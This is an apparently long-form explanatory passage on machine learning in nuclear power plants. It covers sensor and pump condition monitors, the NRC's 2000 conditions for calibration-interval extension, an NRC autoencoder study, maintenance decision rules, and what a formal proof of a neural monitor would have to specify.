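|---|---|
| Sensor readings, calibration records and the periods that engineers excluded | Nobody can tell which data represented a healthy pump |
| Training and data-preparation code, with every setting | A different learning rate or stopping point gives different numbers |
| Random seeds | The starting values and the order of the examples change |
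| Exact versions of libraries and the compiler | The same seed may produce a different random sequence, and default settings may differ |
| Processor type, number format and order of operations | Rounding differs |

Rounding matters because computers keep a limited number of digits. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Parallel processors can vary the order of addition from run to run.

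Training may shrink or magnify such a difference. If each step increased it by 0.1 per cent, a difference of 1 part in 10 quadrillion would grow to 1 part in 100 after about 32,000 steps. Training takes about 131,000 steps if it goes through six months of one-minute readings 50 times, using 100 sets of readings per step.

For a network this small, the engineers can avoid the problem by training on one ordinary processor in a fixed order. Basic arithmetic follows a published standard, so a future computer could imitate the old one exactly. Some functions, such as logarithms, can differ in the last digit between libraries, so the archive should contain the libraries themselves, not just their names. Large models trained on many graphics processors are much harder to reproduce to the last digit.

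Preserving the meaning of sensor readings will be harder than storing them. Six months of one-minute readings from 20 sensors come to about 5 million numbers, or roughly 21 megabytes. But a column of temperatures will be of little use in 2066 unless someone recorded which sensor produced it, when technicians last calibrated that sensor and which pump was in place.

If engineers cannot make an exact copy of the model, they can retrain from the archived data and check that the new model performs as well as the original. They would have to decide beforehand how closely the two must match, and keep some of the recorded faults out of training for the comparison, though most plants have few to spare.

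## What does machine learning do in nuclear plants today?

Most machine learning in nuclear plants monitors sensors and equipment, and a person decides what to do when it raises an alarm. In September 2025 the IAEA described AI as an emerging technology, with most proposed uses at nuclear plants still in pilot phases. Sensor monitoring is older. American plants were running simple versions in the 1990s, and the NRC worked out in some detail what it would expect before an owner could rely on such a system.

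### How a monitor decides that something is wrong

Most monitors work like the pump network described earlier, raising an alarm when a reading is further from the model's estimate than noise would explain. Engineers first remove spikes and other bad data from the record of normal running. They call the monitoring "on-line" because the data come from a running plant, but the calculation may run only once every three months.

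Plant owners first wanted machine learning to monitor the sensors themselves. Technicians have traditionally calibrated a plant's important sensors by hand at every refuelling. The first volume of the NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2005) estimates that this involves 50 to 150 channels at $900 to $2,000 each, or $45,000 to $300,000 per refuelling. Fewer than 5% of the channels need correction. An unnecessary calibration can leave a good instrument worse than before, and a fault that develops a week after the plant restarts may go unnoticed until the next refuelling.

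The simplest monitors compare sensors that measure the same thing. Suppose three sensors read 155.0, 155.2 and 157.0 bar, and sensors count as agreeing if they are within 0.5 bar of each other. An EPRI program of the 1990s would give the third sensor no weight, because it agrees with neither of the others, and would estimate the pressure as 155.1 bar. The third sensor's reading is 1.9 bar above that estimate. A plain average of all three would be 155.7 bar, which would make the error look like only 1.3 bar.

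Comparing identical sensors can't reveal a fault they all share. At Millstone 3 in Connecticut in 1987, oil leaked slowly out of a group of pressure transmitters, and they all drifted in the same direction. The plant stayed within its design limits. The Tennessee engineers knew of no other case like it in several decades of operation.

### Monitoring by similarity

Other monitors use sensors that measure different but related things. The best known of the older methods is the multivariate state estimation technique (MSET). Argonne National Laboratory, which developed MSET, rates it as more sensitive and reliable than simple alarm limits and neural networks. *On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Extension* (Hines, 2009) lists it as one of three methods that the NRC's contractors studied in depth, along with kernel regression, a simpler relative of MSET, and a type of neural network.

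Kernel regression does not fit any weights in advance. The monitor stores a selection of past readings and compares each new set with all of them. In this invented example, the monitor has stored four pairs of pump flow and bearing temperature. The pump is now at 100% flow, where its bearing should be at 64 °C, but the bearing reads 71 °C. The monitor measures the distance d from the new pair to each stored pair, where

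d² = (difference in flow)² + (difference in temperature)²,

and gives each stored pair a weight proportional to exp(−d²/18). The 18 is a setting that controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

| Stored flow (%) | Stored temperature (°C) | d² | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 58 | 269 | Almost nothing |
| 95 | 61 | 125 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 64 | 49 | 38.8% |
| 105 | 67 | 41 | 60.6% |

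The weighted average of the stored pairs gives an estimate of 103.0% flow and 65.8 °C. The bearing is 7 degrees too hot, but the heat makes the pump look as if it is running at higher flow, so the monitor shows a gap of only 5.2 degrees. It also shows the flow sensor reading 3 points low, although nothing is wrong with that sensor.

Engineers call this effect spillover. It generally shrinks as the model uses more sensors, because one bad reading counts for less. But an irrelevant sensor adds noise to the estimates, and leaving out a relevant one biases them. Developers therefore pick groups of sensors whose readings are closely correlated, usually with fewer than 30 sensors each.

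MSET refines the same idea. Its estimate is

A · (Aᵀ ⊗ A)⁻¹ · (Aᵀ ⊗ x),

where x is the new set of readings, the columns of A are the stored sets, and ⊗ measures similarity where ordinary algebra would multiply. The last bracket does the job of the weights in the table. The inverse matrix corrects for stored sets that resemble each other, so a new set that exactly matches a stored one gets that stored set back as its estimate. The computer needs to work out the inverse only once, because it does not depend on x.

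Similarity methods fail differently from neural networks when the plant moves beyond its old range. Suppose an uprate takes the pump to 115% flow and a healthy bearing runs at 73 °C. The nearest stored pair, 105% and 67 °C, gets practically all the weight, so the monitor reports that both sensors are reading high. A neural network would have continued along a straight line, which is right here only because temperature happens to rise in a straight line with flow.

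The third volume of the NRC's *Technical Review* contains seven case studies of what happens when such assumptions fail. One covers readings outside the training data. Another covers models trained on faulty data, containing outliers or readings from a sensor that was stuck or had already drifted.

### The NRC's 14 conditions of 2000

In 1998 EPRI asked the NRC to let plants calibrate their sensors less often if they monitored them. At each refuelling, a plant would calibrate at least one sensor from each redundant group, along with any sensor the monitor had found to be out of calibration. With four sensors in a group and 24 months between refuellings, each sensor would be calibrated at least once every eight years, the longest interval EPRI proposed.

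The NRC staff had four objections:

- The monitor checks a sensor only at the value where the plant normally runs, and not at the trip limit.
- The model's estimate is less accurate than the reference signal a technician uses.
- Nobody can trace that estimate back to a national measurement standard.
- Technicians would look at the instruments less often, and might miss other signs of trouble.

EPRI replied that the staff should judge the method as a whole. It argued that a monitor checks every sensor far more often than a technician does, that one sensor in each group would still get a traceable calibration, and that the limits could allow for the model's uncertainty. The V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina told the NRC that it had used EPRI's averaging program for eight years and that the benefits far outweighed a small loss in safety.

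The NRC accepted the concept on 24 July 2000, but any plant that wanted the longer interval had to apply for a licence amendment and meet 14 conditions. It did not review or endorse either of the two algorithms EPRI had described, and left the choice to the plant.

| Condition | What the plant must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Show that the weaknesses of monitoring have an insignificant effect on safety, and put a bound on the estimate's uncertainty |
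| 2 | Leave out sensors that normally sit at the top or bottom of their range, unless it can justify including them |
| 3 | Show that the algorithm can tell a real change in the plant from a drifting sensor, or use procedures to the same end |
| 4 | Add an allowance for checking a sensor at only one value |
| 5 | Set the alarm limits by the same method as the trip limits |
| 6, 7 | Choose the "acceptable" band so that drift inside it stays within its allowance, with high confidence (95%/95%) |
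| 8 | Write into the technical specifications the deviation at which a sensor counts as inoperable |
| 9 | Show that all these limits respect the plant's safety analysis |
| 10 | Keep to the plant's licensing basis and its layers of defence against instrument failure |
| 11 | Isolate the monitor from the safety-related instruments |
| 12 | Apply Appendix B quality assurance to the engineering, and verify and validate the software |
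| 13 | Control the measuring equipment, and control changes to the software and algorithm |
| 14 | Test every function with simulated signals of known accuracy before first use and before each scheduled check |

Conditions 5 to 9 depend on two limits, which divide a sensor's deviation into three zones. Below the first limit the sensor is acceptable. Between the two, the plant must calibrate it at the next refuelling. Beyond the second, the plant must treat the sensor as inoperable. If the sources of error are independent, the second limit is

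√(D² + T² + C² − E² − P²).

D is the drift that the trip-limit calculation already allows for, T is the test equipment error, and C is the calibration error. E is the uncertainty of the model's estimate, and P is the allowance for checking at only one value.

Suppose the calculation allows for 1% of drift over an 18-month cycle and the plant checks every three months. Because a sensor can drift further before the next check, D is 15/18 of 1%, or 0.83%. If T is 0.3%, C is 0.5%, E is 0.4% and P is 0.2%, the limit is 0.91%. If a poorer model raises E to 0.8%, the limit falls to 0.60%. If E is 1.0%, the sum under the root is negative and the sensor has no room to drift. A model can therefore raise correct alarms and still be too uncertain to be useful.

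None of the 14 conditions requires the plant to explain how the model reaches its estimate. The NRC could probably omit this requirement because a technician can test a sensor on a bench to find out whether the monitor was right. A forecast of bearing failure is harder to check because confirming it means opening the pump.

The NRC concluded that monitoring, taken as a whole, gives more assurance that sensors work throughout a cycle than one calibration at each refuelling. Even so, owners were slow to take up the offer, and no American plant had received the amendment when the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory published *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*.

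The change came through a different method, which AMS, the Analysis and Measurement Services Corporation, described to the NRC as an alternative to EPRI's. AMS had worked on sensor monitoring for the NRC in the 1990s. In August 2021 the NRC approved AMS's report on pressure, level and flow transmitters, and in September 2022 NRC staff met the owner of the Vogtle plant in Georgia to discuss a request based on the method. AMS says the NRC has since approved amendments for six reactors, and AMS lists requests for 11 more.

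AMS's *Online Monitoring Technology to Extend Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2021) compares monitoring results with later manual calibrations at Sizewell B and at McGuire, in North Carolina. The NRC staff questioned AMS about a few cases in the supporting data where transmitters had drifted in the unsafe direction. A transmitter that reads low would delay a high-pressure trip, so these errors matter more than false alarms, which take up an afternoon of a technician's time.

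### The NRC's own pump monitor

NRC staff built one of the newer models to learn how they behave. Their model, described in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025), monitored the two recirculation pumps of a boiling water reactor, in which water boils in the core. These pumps drive water through the core, and the reactor's power rises and falls with their flow.

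All the data came from a full-scope simulator normally used to train operators. The staff ran it at full power for about four hours and recorded 46 quantities every second, which gave 14,878 sets of readings. They then used expert judgment and trial runs to choose seven of the quantities: reactor power and, for each pump, the flow and the pressures at the upper and lower shaft seals.

Their detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and then tries to rebuild them, like the small pump network in the earlier example. It looks at a window of several seconds at a time (the staff tried 10, 15 and 20), and its layers carry information forward from one second to the next. A layer of this type with n inputs and m units has 4m(n + m + 1) fitted numbers, which gives:

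| Layer | Inputs | Units | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 128 | 69,632 |
| 2 | 128 | 64 | 49,408 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 33,024 |
| 4 | 64 | 128 | 98,816 |
| Output | 128 | 7 | 903 |
| Total | | | 251,783 |

The network has more than two fitted numbers for each of the 14,878 × 7 = 104,146 readings it learned from. Large networks often work well under such conditions, but with this many fitted numbers, a low error on the training data is weak evidence that the model is good. The staff had chosen the layer sizes arbitrarily as a starting point.

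The detector's alarm depends on the mean squared error, the average of (reading − estimate)² over the window. During normal operation, this error averaged 0.618, with a standard deviation of 0.061. The staff first set the alarm threshold at the largest error in the training data, but ordinary variation set off the alarm, so they doubled the threshold.

Villarreal and colleagues warn that a higher threshold can miss small faults. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest normal error was three standard deviations above the average, or about 0.80. The first threshold would then catch a single reading that was wrong by about 1.1 units, while the doubled threshold would need an error of about 2.6 units. They suggest setting the threshold by comparing the spread of normal errors with the errors that realistic faults produce.

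A second network classifies the fault as one of six: a runaway, an upper seal failure or a lower seal failure in either of the two pumps. The staff trained and tested it on 3,000 simulated minutes, 500 for each fault, with severity rising from 0.1% to 50% in steps of 0.1%. It reached 99.92% accuracy. Because it has no "healthy" category, it assigns a fault to any input and depends on the detector to screen out normal operation.

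The staff then tested the two networks together on 27 one-hour simulations, in which faults of different severities began 10 to 30 minutes after the start. The detector detected all 27 faults, and the second network identified each one correctly. The average delay was 7.4 seconds, and the 95th percentile was 42.5 seconds.

This is a good result, but it supports a fairly modest claim. Under the zero-failure rule, 27 successes out of 27 show with 99% confidence that the system misses no more than about 1 fault in 6, but only if the 27 were a fair sample of real faults. The simulator started all of these faults instantaneously. Villarreal and colleagues could not say how the second network would respond to a fault that develops slowly, which is how a bearing usually wears out.

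The evidence on false alarms is even weaker. The 27 runs contain 8.5 hours of normal operation before the faults begin. If the detector raised no false alarms in that time, the same rule supports only a claim of fewer than one every 1.8 hours. The runs also started from the same point in a simulator, and the staff note that its data lack the noise of a real plant, so the 8.5 hours may be much less varied than they seem.

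The most useful result came from a fault that the system was not designed for. The staff simulated a leaking heat exchanger tube and retrained the second network with the leak as a seventh fault. The network performed worse, and its training on the original six faults also suffered. The detector could not tell the leak from normal running. The leak probably had little effect on any of the seven readings, in which case adjusting the threshold or the network would not have helped. Whoever chose those seven quantities out of 46 would have had to consider tube leaks.

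In another simulator study for the NRC, *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring*, Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined leaks through the thermal barrier of the coolant pumps in a pressurised water reactor. Their network used 53 readings to estimate the size of the leak, up to 50 gallons (about 190 litres) a minute. They chose the fault first and measured how closely each reading followed the leak rate. They also built separate datasets for the beginning, middle and end of life, whereas the NRC's recirculation pump monitor had data only from full power.

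Villarreal and colleagues did not test their system on plant data or at reduced power. A boiling water reactor loses power slowly for weeks before some refuellings, and the autoencoder might well classify that whole period as a fault.

### From an alarm to a work order

At a public meeting that the NRC held on 19 May 2026, vendors described the usual monitoring sequence. Sensor data leads to an alert, followed by a first check by an engineer, confirmation of the cause, a risk assessment, a work order and maintenance by a technician. The slides published with Iyengar's (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, include two cases from companies that sell monitoring. Neither company named the plant.

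In Curtiss-Wright's case, the oil in a support bearing had warmed by about 20 °F (11 °C). The company's analysts alerted the plant and asked whether the oil cooler was working. The control system showed the "B" oil pump as running, but staff went to look and found it stopped. It had tripped soon after starting, without an alarm. Staff started the "A" pump and the temperature fell. The slides label the part an "AH" bearing, which may stand for air heater, a machine found in coal-fired stations, so the case may not be from a nuclear plant.

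In Metroscope's turbine case, its software found after a start-up that the plant was producing 6 megawatts less than it should, and attributed the loss to steam leaking through a drain. It could not identify which drain, but a second model, which tracks valve positions during start-ups, singled out three drain valves that had stayed open. Operators closed them and recovered the 6 megawatts, which would amount to about 52,600 megawatt-hours over a full year. Metroscope diagnoses the steam cycle with a physical model of the plant and uses machine learning for other tasks, so the recovery is not clearly a success for machine learning.

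The meeting also showed that people still do much of the work. According to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), bad or unreliable instruments cause most of the alarms from Curtiss-Wright's software. Finding these instruments is useful, but an engineer has to rule out an instrument fault before anyone opens a pump. Curtiss-Wright listed its difficulties as poor communication, not knowing what the plant's operators were doing, lack of follow-up and too little time. Metroscope's Giancarlo Lenci described engineers who judge severity from experience and schedule work around when people are available.

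Lenci proposed ranking the work by confidence in the diagnosis multiplied by the consequence of the fault. The invented figures below show how this could change the order.

| Alarm | Chance that the fault is real | Cost if nobody acts | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant pump bearing running hot | 30% | $5,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Drain valve leaking 6 MW for 90 days | 90% | $518,000 | $466,000 |
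| Temperature sensor stuck | 95% | $20,000 | $19,000 |

The bearing alarm comes first even though it is the most likely to be wrong. The next step would be a cheap check, perhaps a vibration measurement, to raise or lower the 30% estimate.

The plant must also decide when to make the repair. Suppose the measurement confirms the fault, the bearing now has a 2% chance of failing in any week, and a special shutdown to replace it costs $300,000. If the next refuelling is ten weeks away, the chance of failure before then is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, and waiting has an expected cost of about $900,000, so the plant should replace the bearing now. If the refuelling is two weeks away, the chance is 4%, the expected cost is about $200,000, and the plant should wait. Jacob Farber of Idaho National Laboratory presented a more elaborate version of this calculation at the meeting. It estimates how the failure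 rate changes over time and adds the cost of lost generation and regulatory action.

Owners can't make every maintenance decision on cost alone. The Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65, requires them to monitor the performance or condition of specified equipment, including some that is not safety-related, closely enough to be reasonably sure that it can perform its function. If equipment falls short of the owner's goals, the owner must correct the problem. The owner must also review its monitoring and maintenance at least once per refuelling cycle, with no more than 24 months between reviews. Before taking equipment out of service for maintenance, the owner must assess and manage the added risk. A monitor that recommends repairing a pump can't account for a backup pump that is already disassembled unless it receives that information.

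The Maintenance Rule lets owners choose how they monitor, but the testing rules are stricter. Under 10 CFR 50.55a, plants must test certain pumps and valves at fixed intervals, regardless of their condition, under an American Society of Mechanical Engineers code. Godbole and colleagues see this fixed schedule as the main limitation that monitoring could remove. The NRC is studying whether monitoring could replace the quarterly tests of check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction. For new reactors, TerraPower told the May meeting that it intends to meet the newer edition of the testing code at its Natrium plant in Wyoming by monitoring valves continuously. Maintenance engineers would still decide when to repair the valves. The company hopes eventually to monitor nine units from one place.

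### Results at operating plants

France has the broadest experience. EDF monitors sensors by a method much like EPRI's weighted average, and according to the NRC's review, it had done so at 54 stations with regulatory approval. That number matches EDF's 34 units of 900 megawatts and 20 of 1,300, so the review was probably counting reactors, not stations. EDF reported that it detected drifting sensors early and saved money, but the review doesn't give the amount saved.

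In Britain, Sizewell B used AMS's services to monitor its safety-related sensors. According to an EPRI document published by the NRC, British Energy, then the plant's owner, aimed to cover nearly 2,500 transmitters, including many on the steam side. In the United States, all three reactors at Palo Verde in Arizona used a commercial version of MSET to monitor equipment. The software detected a failed temperature sensor in a coolant pipe and a failed coolant pump seal. By 2005 the owner had still not decided whether longer calibration intervals would justify the cost of a licence amendment.

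Utilities tend to report results like these, listing particular faults caught and stating in general terms that money was saved. Calculating detection coverage would also require the number of faults the monitor missed. The IAEA acknowledges that the value of early AI projects is hard to quantify. A tool may do its task well and still save nothing, for example if a person has to check all its output.

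Better data may be on the way. At the May meeting, Farber said that Idaho National Laboratory had obtained real plant data through a group of utilities, and more than 1,000 sensor hours for practical testing. A thousand hours is modest for a monitor that may have to run for years, since a single sensor produces that much in six weeks, but it is a different kind of evidence from simulator data.

Sweden's nuclear regulator commissioned a wider survey, *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), which covers published uses in safety analysis, operation and maintenance. Håkansson and Blackett found a shortage of good data and little guidance on which algorithm suits which job, but they recommend that the industry continue to explore and introduce these methods.

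### Inspection, fuel and documents

Some of the more mature uses are in tasks where a person can check the result. During a refuelling, inspectors scan welds with ultrasound, which produces large volumes of data, nearly all of it showing sound metal. Neural networks can mark the places that deserve a closer look, and an expert then judges them. The IAEA reports that tools for inspecting welds between different metals and the openings in the reactor vessel's head have reached field trials.

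Fuel planning also suits these methods, because engineers do it months before the core operates. At boiling water reactors, engineers already plan reloads with the help of a model that predicts how much moisture the steam will carry. Too much moisture damages the turbine and spreads radioactivity to places where people work. Another model learns how planning software's predictions for past cores differed from the plant's measurements, and corrects the next prediction accordingly. Even if a model is wrong, operators still measure the core as it runs and must keep it within its licensed limits.

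Document assistants are the newest of these tools. Plants hold decades of fault reports, work orders, manuals and inspection records, often in separate databases that allow only keyword searches. Large language models can search these records by meaning and summarise the results. Utilities also use the models to draft training material and test questions. Several plants use AI to sort staff reports of problems by severity, which saves hours of reading and makes the sorting more consistent. One utility trains a model on its past refuelling schedules to predict which jobs must wait for which others.

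A wrong summary is less dangerous than a wrong trip signal, but harder to notice than a false alarm from a pump. The IAEA points out that utilities must build on models that someone else has trained, so they know less about the training data and are less able to predict how the models will behave. The sensible way to use an assistant is to have it show the original document for an engineer to read. Sorting reports by severity needs more care than searching them, because if a model files a serious report under "minor", nobody may read it again for some time.

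### What AI is kept away from

The NRC describes five levels of AI involvement. At level 0 a plant uses no AI. At levels 1 and 2 AI assists or augments human decision-making. At level 3 the machine decides under human supervision, and at level 4 it decides with no human intervention. The monitors, inspection tools and document assistants described above are at levels 1 and 2.

Wired circuits and fixed programs still control the reactor trip. Under the conditions set in 2000, even a sensor monitor may read data from the protection channels only through adequate isolation, and the trip limits stay unchanged. The monitor can alert a technician that a pressure sensor needs calibrating, but the sensor keeps voting in the trip logic until a person acts. The IAEA notes that the internal logic of deep networks is so hard to follow that engineers can test them only by performance and other indirect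 methods, which may rule them out where a regulator requires formal verification.

Control is less clear-cut, since much of it is not safety-related. The IAEA lists plant control as a possible use of AI and suggests that a support system could adjust controller settings. In the control room, however, it sees AI mainly as a virtual assistant to the operator. Farber's research at Idaho combines control theory with machine learning, and one of its aims is to operate advanced reactors autonomously. His group has released an open-source control and optimisation tool called COMMAND.

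A monitoring system can also begin to influence control without anyone planning it. Researchers applied neural networks to the core cooling sensors of ETRR-2, a research reactor in Egypt. Their system detects a faulty sensor, isolates its reading and sends the monitoring system an estimate in its place. This helps as long as the estimate is good and a person knows it is an estimate. If an operator or an automatic controller treats it as a real measurement, the network's error directly affects how the reactor is run.

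## What would a formal proof of a machine-learning monitor have to state?

A formal proof needs a specification, and the pump network described earlier has none. A monitor simple enough to prove correct by hand shows what a specification would have to contain.

### A monitor with a short proof

Suppose engineers know that when a certain pump is healthy, its pressure in bar is 0.7 times its flow in per cent, give or take 0.5 bar for noise. At full flow, that comes to 70 bar. The monitor multiplies the flow by 0.7, subtracts the result from the measured pressure and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds 0.6 bar in either direction. Two claims have short proofs:

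- The monitor never raises a false alarm. With a healthy pump the gap consists only of noise, which is at most 0.5 bar, and 0.5 is less than 0.6.
- The monitor catches every fault that shifts the pressure by more than 1.1 bar. Noise can cancel at most 0.5 bar of the shift, so the gap is more than 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 bar.

These proofs cover every possible flow, including those at which the pump has never run. Faults between 0.1 and 1.1 bar may or may not set off the alarm, depending on the noise at that moment.

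If wear raises the true constant by 1%, to 0.707, a healthy pump produces 70.7 bar at full flow, but the monitor still expects 70. The gap is now 0.7 bar plus noise, or between 0.2 and 1.2 bar, and the healthy pump sets off alarms. A fault that lowers the pressure by 1.2 bar gives a gap of −0.5 bar plus noise. If the noise is +0.5 bar, the gap is zero and the monitor misses a fault that the proof covered.

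The proof contains no mistake. It shows that if the pump follows the 0.7 rule to within 0.5 bar, the monitor behaves as claimed, and the pump has stopped following the rule. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, express this relationship with a formula from the software researchers Zave and Jackson:

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for the assumptions about the world (the 0.7 rule), S for the specification of the machine (alarm above 0.6 bar) and R for what people want (every large fault caught, no false alarms). The symbol ⊨ means that D and S together guarantee R. If D is false, R can fail even if S looks correct. Bennaceur and colleagues add that D is often implicit for trained models, because their behaviour depends on the conditions in the training data.

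Engineers can include the drift in the assumption, but this makes the monitor less sensitive. If a healthy pump may show a gap of up to 1.2 bar, the alarm threshold must be higher, say 1.3 bar, and the monitor is then guaranteed to catch only faults above 1.3 + 1.2 = 2.5 bar. Allowing for 1% drift more than doubles the smallest fault the monitor is guaranteed to catch. The monitor also cannot check the assumption, because at full flow a 1% drift and a 0.7 bar fault produce the same gap. Staff need other evidence that the assumption holds, such as a fresh calibration of the flow meter.

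### Six claims about the NRC's pump detector

According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), most verification tools handle properties of one form, which pairs a precondition on the network's inputs with a postcondition on its outputs. The tool must show that every input meeting the precondition gives an output meeting the postcondition, so a single counterexample refutes the property.

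The hand-proved monitor had two such properties, but a neural monitor in a plant would need more. The table lists these properties for the detector that NRC staff built for recirculation pumps. In the table, x is a ten-second window of seven readings, E(x) is the detector's mean squared error on that window, and T is the alarm threshold. The values 1%, 60 seconds, 0.1 and 0.0001 are illustrative, since the staff set no such requirements.

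| Claim | Statement for the pump detector |
|---|---|
| No false alarms | For every window x in a defined normal set, E(x) is at most T |
| Timely detection | For every listed fault of at least 1% severity, starting from any normal state, E(x) exceeds T within 60 seconds |
| Stable output | If two windows differ by no more than the sensors' error, their values of E differ by at most 0.1 |
| Safe response | If a reading is missing, late or outside the operating envelope, the output is "no valid result" and never "normal" |
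| Bounded running time | The answer for each window is ready within one second, before the next readings arrive |
| Matching code | For every x, the plant computer's value of E is within 0.0001 of the proved formula's value |

The claim about false alarms depends on the normal set. It holds for the 14,869 ten-second windows in the staff's four-hour recording because the staff set T at twice the largest error found there, and a computer can confirm this without a proof. To cover future operation, the normal set has to include windows that nobody recorded. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual approach, which is to draw a small region around each recorded input and combine the regions. For the pump detector, that would still cover only full power, and it might not cover a real pump even there, because the simulator's data lack a real plant's noise.

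The detection claim matters most for safety, but nothing in the training produces it. Training pushes E down on healthy data but does not push it up on anything else. Developers hope that faults will be harder to reconstruct, but *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that they may not be. Suppose two sensors measure the same pressure, always agree, and read between 60 and 70 bar in the training data. A small network can reconstruct both readings perfectly by returning their average. If the sensors later read 68 and 62, the network returns 65 for both and the error reveals the disagreement. But if both read 90, it returns 90 for both and the error is zero. Bouman and Heskes prove for linear networks that points with zero error exist arbitrarily far from all the training data, and they found similar behaviour in experiments with small non-linear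 networks.

The design of the NRC's detector does little to stop it from copying its input. Its narrowest layer has 64 units and each ten-second window of input has 70 numbers, so the network barely has to compress the data. But the detector caught all 27 simulated faults, which shows that it was not just copying its input in those cases.

No monitor with a threshold can guarantee that sensor error never changes the alarm, because a window whose error is just below T needs only a tiny change to cross it. The stability claim in the table therefore limits how much E can change. Cordeiro and colleagues mention another solution, a form of robustness that permits unstable answers only near the boundary between two decisions.

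Conventional code can handle the safe response. A few lines that run before the network can check that all seven readings have arrived, one second apart and within their limits, and engineers can prove those lines as they would a trip program. The spacing matters because a network trained on evenly spaced readings may raise false alarms on uneven ones, as Villarreal and colleagues warn. A limit of 75 bar on each sensor would also stop the case where both read 90, but not every such case. If a pump normally runs at either 60 or 90 bar, a faulty pump at 75 is within the limits, and Bouman and Heskes found that networks can also reconstruct points between two groups of normal data.

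The running time is the easiest of the six to establish. The network has about 252,000 fitted numbers and uses nearly all of them once for each second of the window, so a window takes roughly 2.5 million multiplications. A modest processor that does 100 million multiplications a second needs about 25 milliseconds, provided that no other program can interrupt it.

Matching the code to the model is difficult. Villarreal and colleagues suggest scaling readings to the range 0 to 1, so that quantities with large values don't dominate. As Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The CAISAR Platform*, this step usually sits outside the network file that a verification tool reads. If the engineers divided pressures by 80 bar in training and the plant's code divides them by 100 bar, a reading of 70 bar enters the network as 0.70 instead of 0.875. A proof based on the training scale would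 then not describe how the network responds to that pressure in the plant.

Rounding causes a further mismatch. Most tools reason about exact real numbers, and Cordeiro and colleagues report that the resulting guarantees do not hold for code that rounds. The annual competition for these tools had a version of this problem. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to meet the input limits exactly. A plant could deal with rounding by leaving a margin, for instance by proving that E stays below T − 0.0001 on the normal set.

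### Who defines a fault?

The trip program had a written limit of 160 bar, which came from a safety analysis. For a monitor, "anomaly" often means only "unlike the training data", which does not define a fault. By that definition, a new pump that runs well may count as an anomaly, while a pump that was already worn during training does not.

*Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a model as a specification learned from data, and warns that the system may behave incorrectly even when its code is correct. A proof needs a specification that does not come from the model, and the two main sources for one are physics and simulation.

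*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) studied neural networks that classified the state of an electricity grid as safe or unsafe. A state counted as safe only if, for example, the grid could lose any one component and stay within its limits. The researchers could prove that a network's answer stayed the same throughout a range of inputs. Equations for the grid give the right answer for any state, so where the network's answer changed, they could calculate whether the grid had really become unsafe or the network was wrong. They then retrained the networks on the mistakes.

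No equation of comparable quality describes how a worn seal changes a pump's readings over several months, so engineers would probably use a simulator. Any error in the simulator carries over into the proof. Suppose that in the simulator a 1% seal failure lowers the seal pressure by 3 bar, and engineers prove that the monitor detects every drop of more than 2 bar. If the same failure on the real pump lowers the pressure by only 1.5 bar, the monitor may miss it. A further difficulty is that "1% severity" in the NRC's study is a setting on a training simulator, which a technician can't measure by opening a real pump.

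A proof based on the simulator's instantaneous faults would likewise cover only sudden ones. A claim about wear would have to state how quickly the fault grows and replace the 60 seconds with days or weeks.

The detection claim is better written in terms of the readings: the monitor raises an alarm if the upper seal pressure stays more than 2 bar from its normal value for ten seconds. Engineers can prove or refute this without a simulator once they have defined the normal value. They can then use maintenance records and tests on real seals to investigate separately whether a failing seal moves the pressure by 2 bar.

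### What the sensors do not show

The heat exchanger leak that the NRC's detector missed shows a limit that no definition can remove.

If a leak doesn't change any of the seven readings, the network gets the same x from the leaking pump as from a healthy one. The network is a fixed formula, so it returns the same E(x) for both. The claim about false alarms requires E(x) to be at most T, and the detection claim requires E(x) to be above T, so no network can satisfy both, whatever its size or training. A proof could establish everything else in the table about the detector, and the plant would still have no protection against tube leaks.

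The same reasoning applies to faults that have a small effect. In the hand-proved monitor, a healthy pump can show any gap from −0.5 to 0.5 bar, and a pump with a 1.0 bar fault can show any gap from 0.5 to 1.5 bar. Because both can produce a gap of exactly 0.5 bar, any monitor that judges a single pair of readings must either miss some 1.0 bar faults or raise some false alarms. The hand-proved monitor is guaranteed to catch every fault above 1.1 bar, so a replacement could lower that threshold by at most 0.1 bar unless it used more readings.

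This makes the specification useful before anybody trains a model. Engineers can list the faults, work out which readings each one changes and by how much, and compare those changes with normal variation. Where the two overlap, the engineers need another sensor. For the tube leak, this comparison might have shown that none of the seven chosen quantities could distinguish it from normal variation.

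### Why not test every input?

The trip program had too many possible inputs to test, but its logic reduced them to 16 cases. The pump detector's inputs do not reduce so easily. Seven readings each second for ten seconds make 70 numbers. If each could take only ten values, there would be 10⁷⁰ possible ten-second windows, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10⁵³ years. Ten values is also very coarse, since a pressure between 0 and 100 bar would be recorded in steps of about 10 bar.

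Most of these windows are physically impossible. For example, reactor power does not jump between zero and 100% every second. But to exclude the impossible windows, someone has to specify which they are, and that again requires defining the plant's behaviour.

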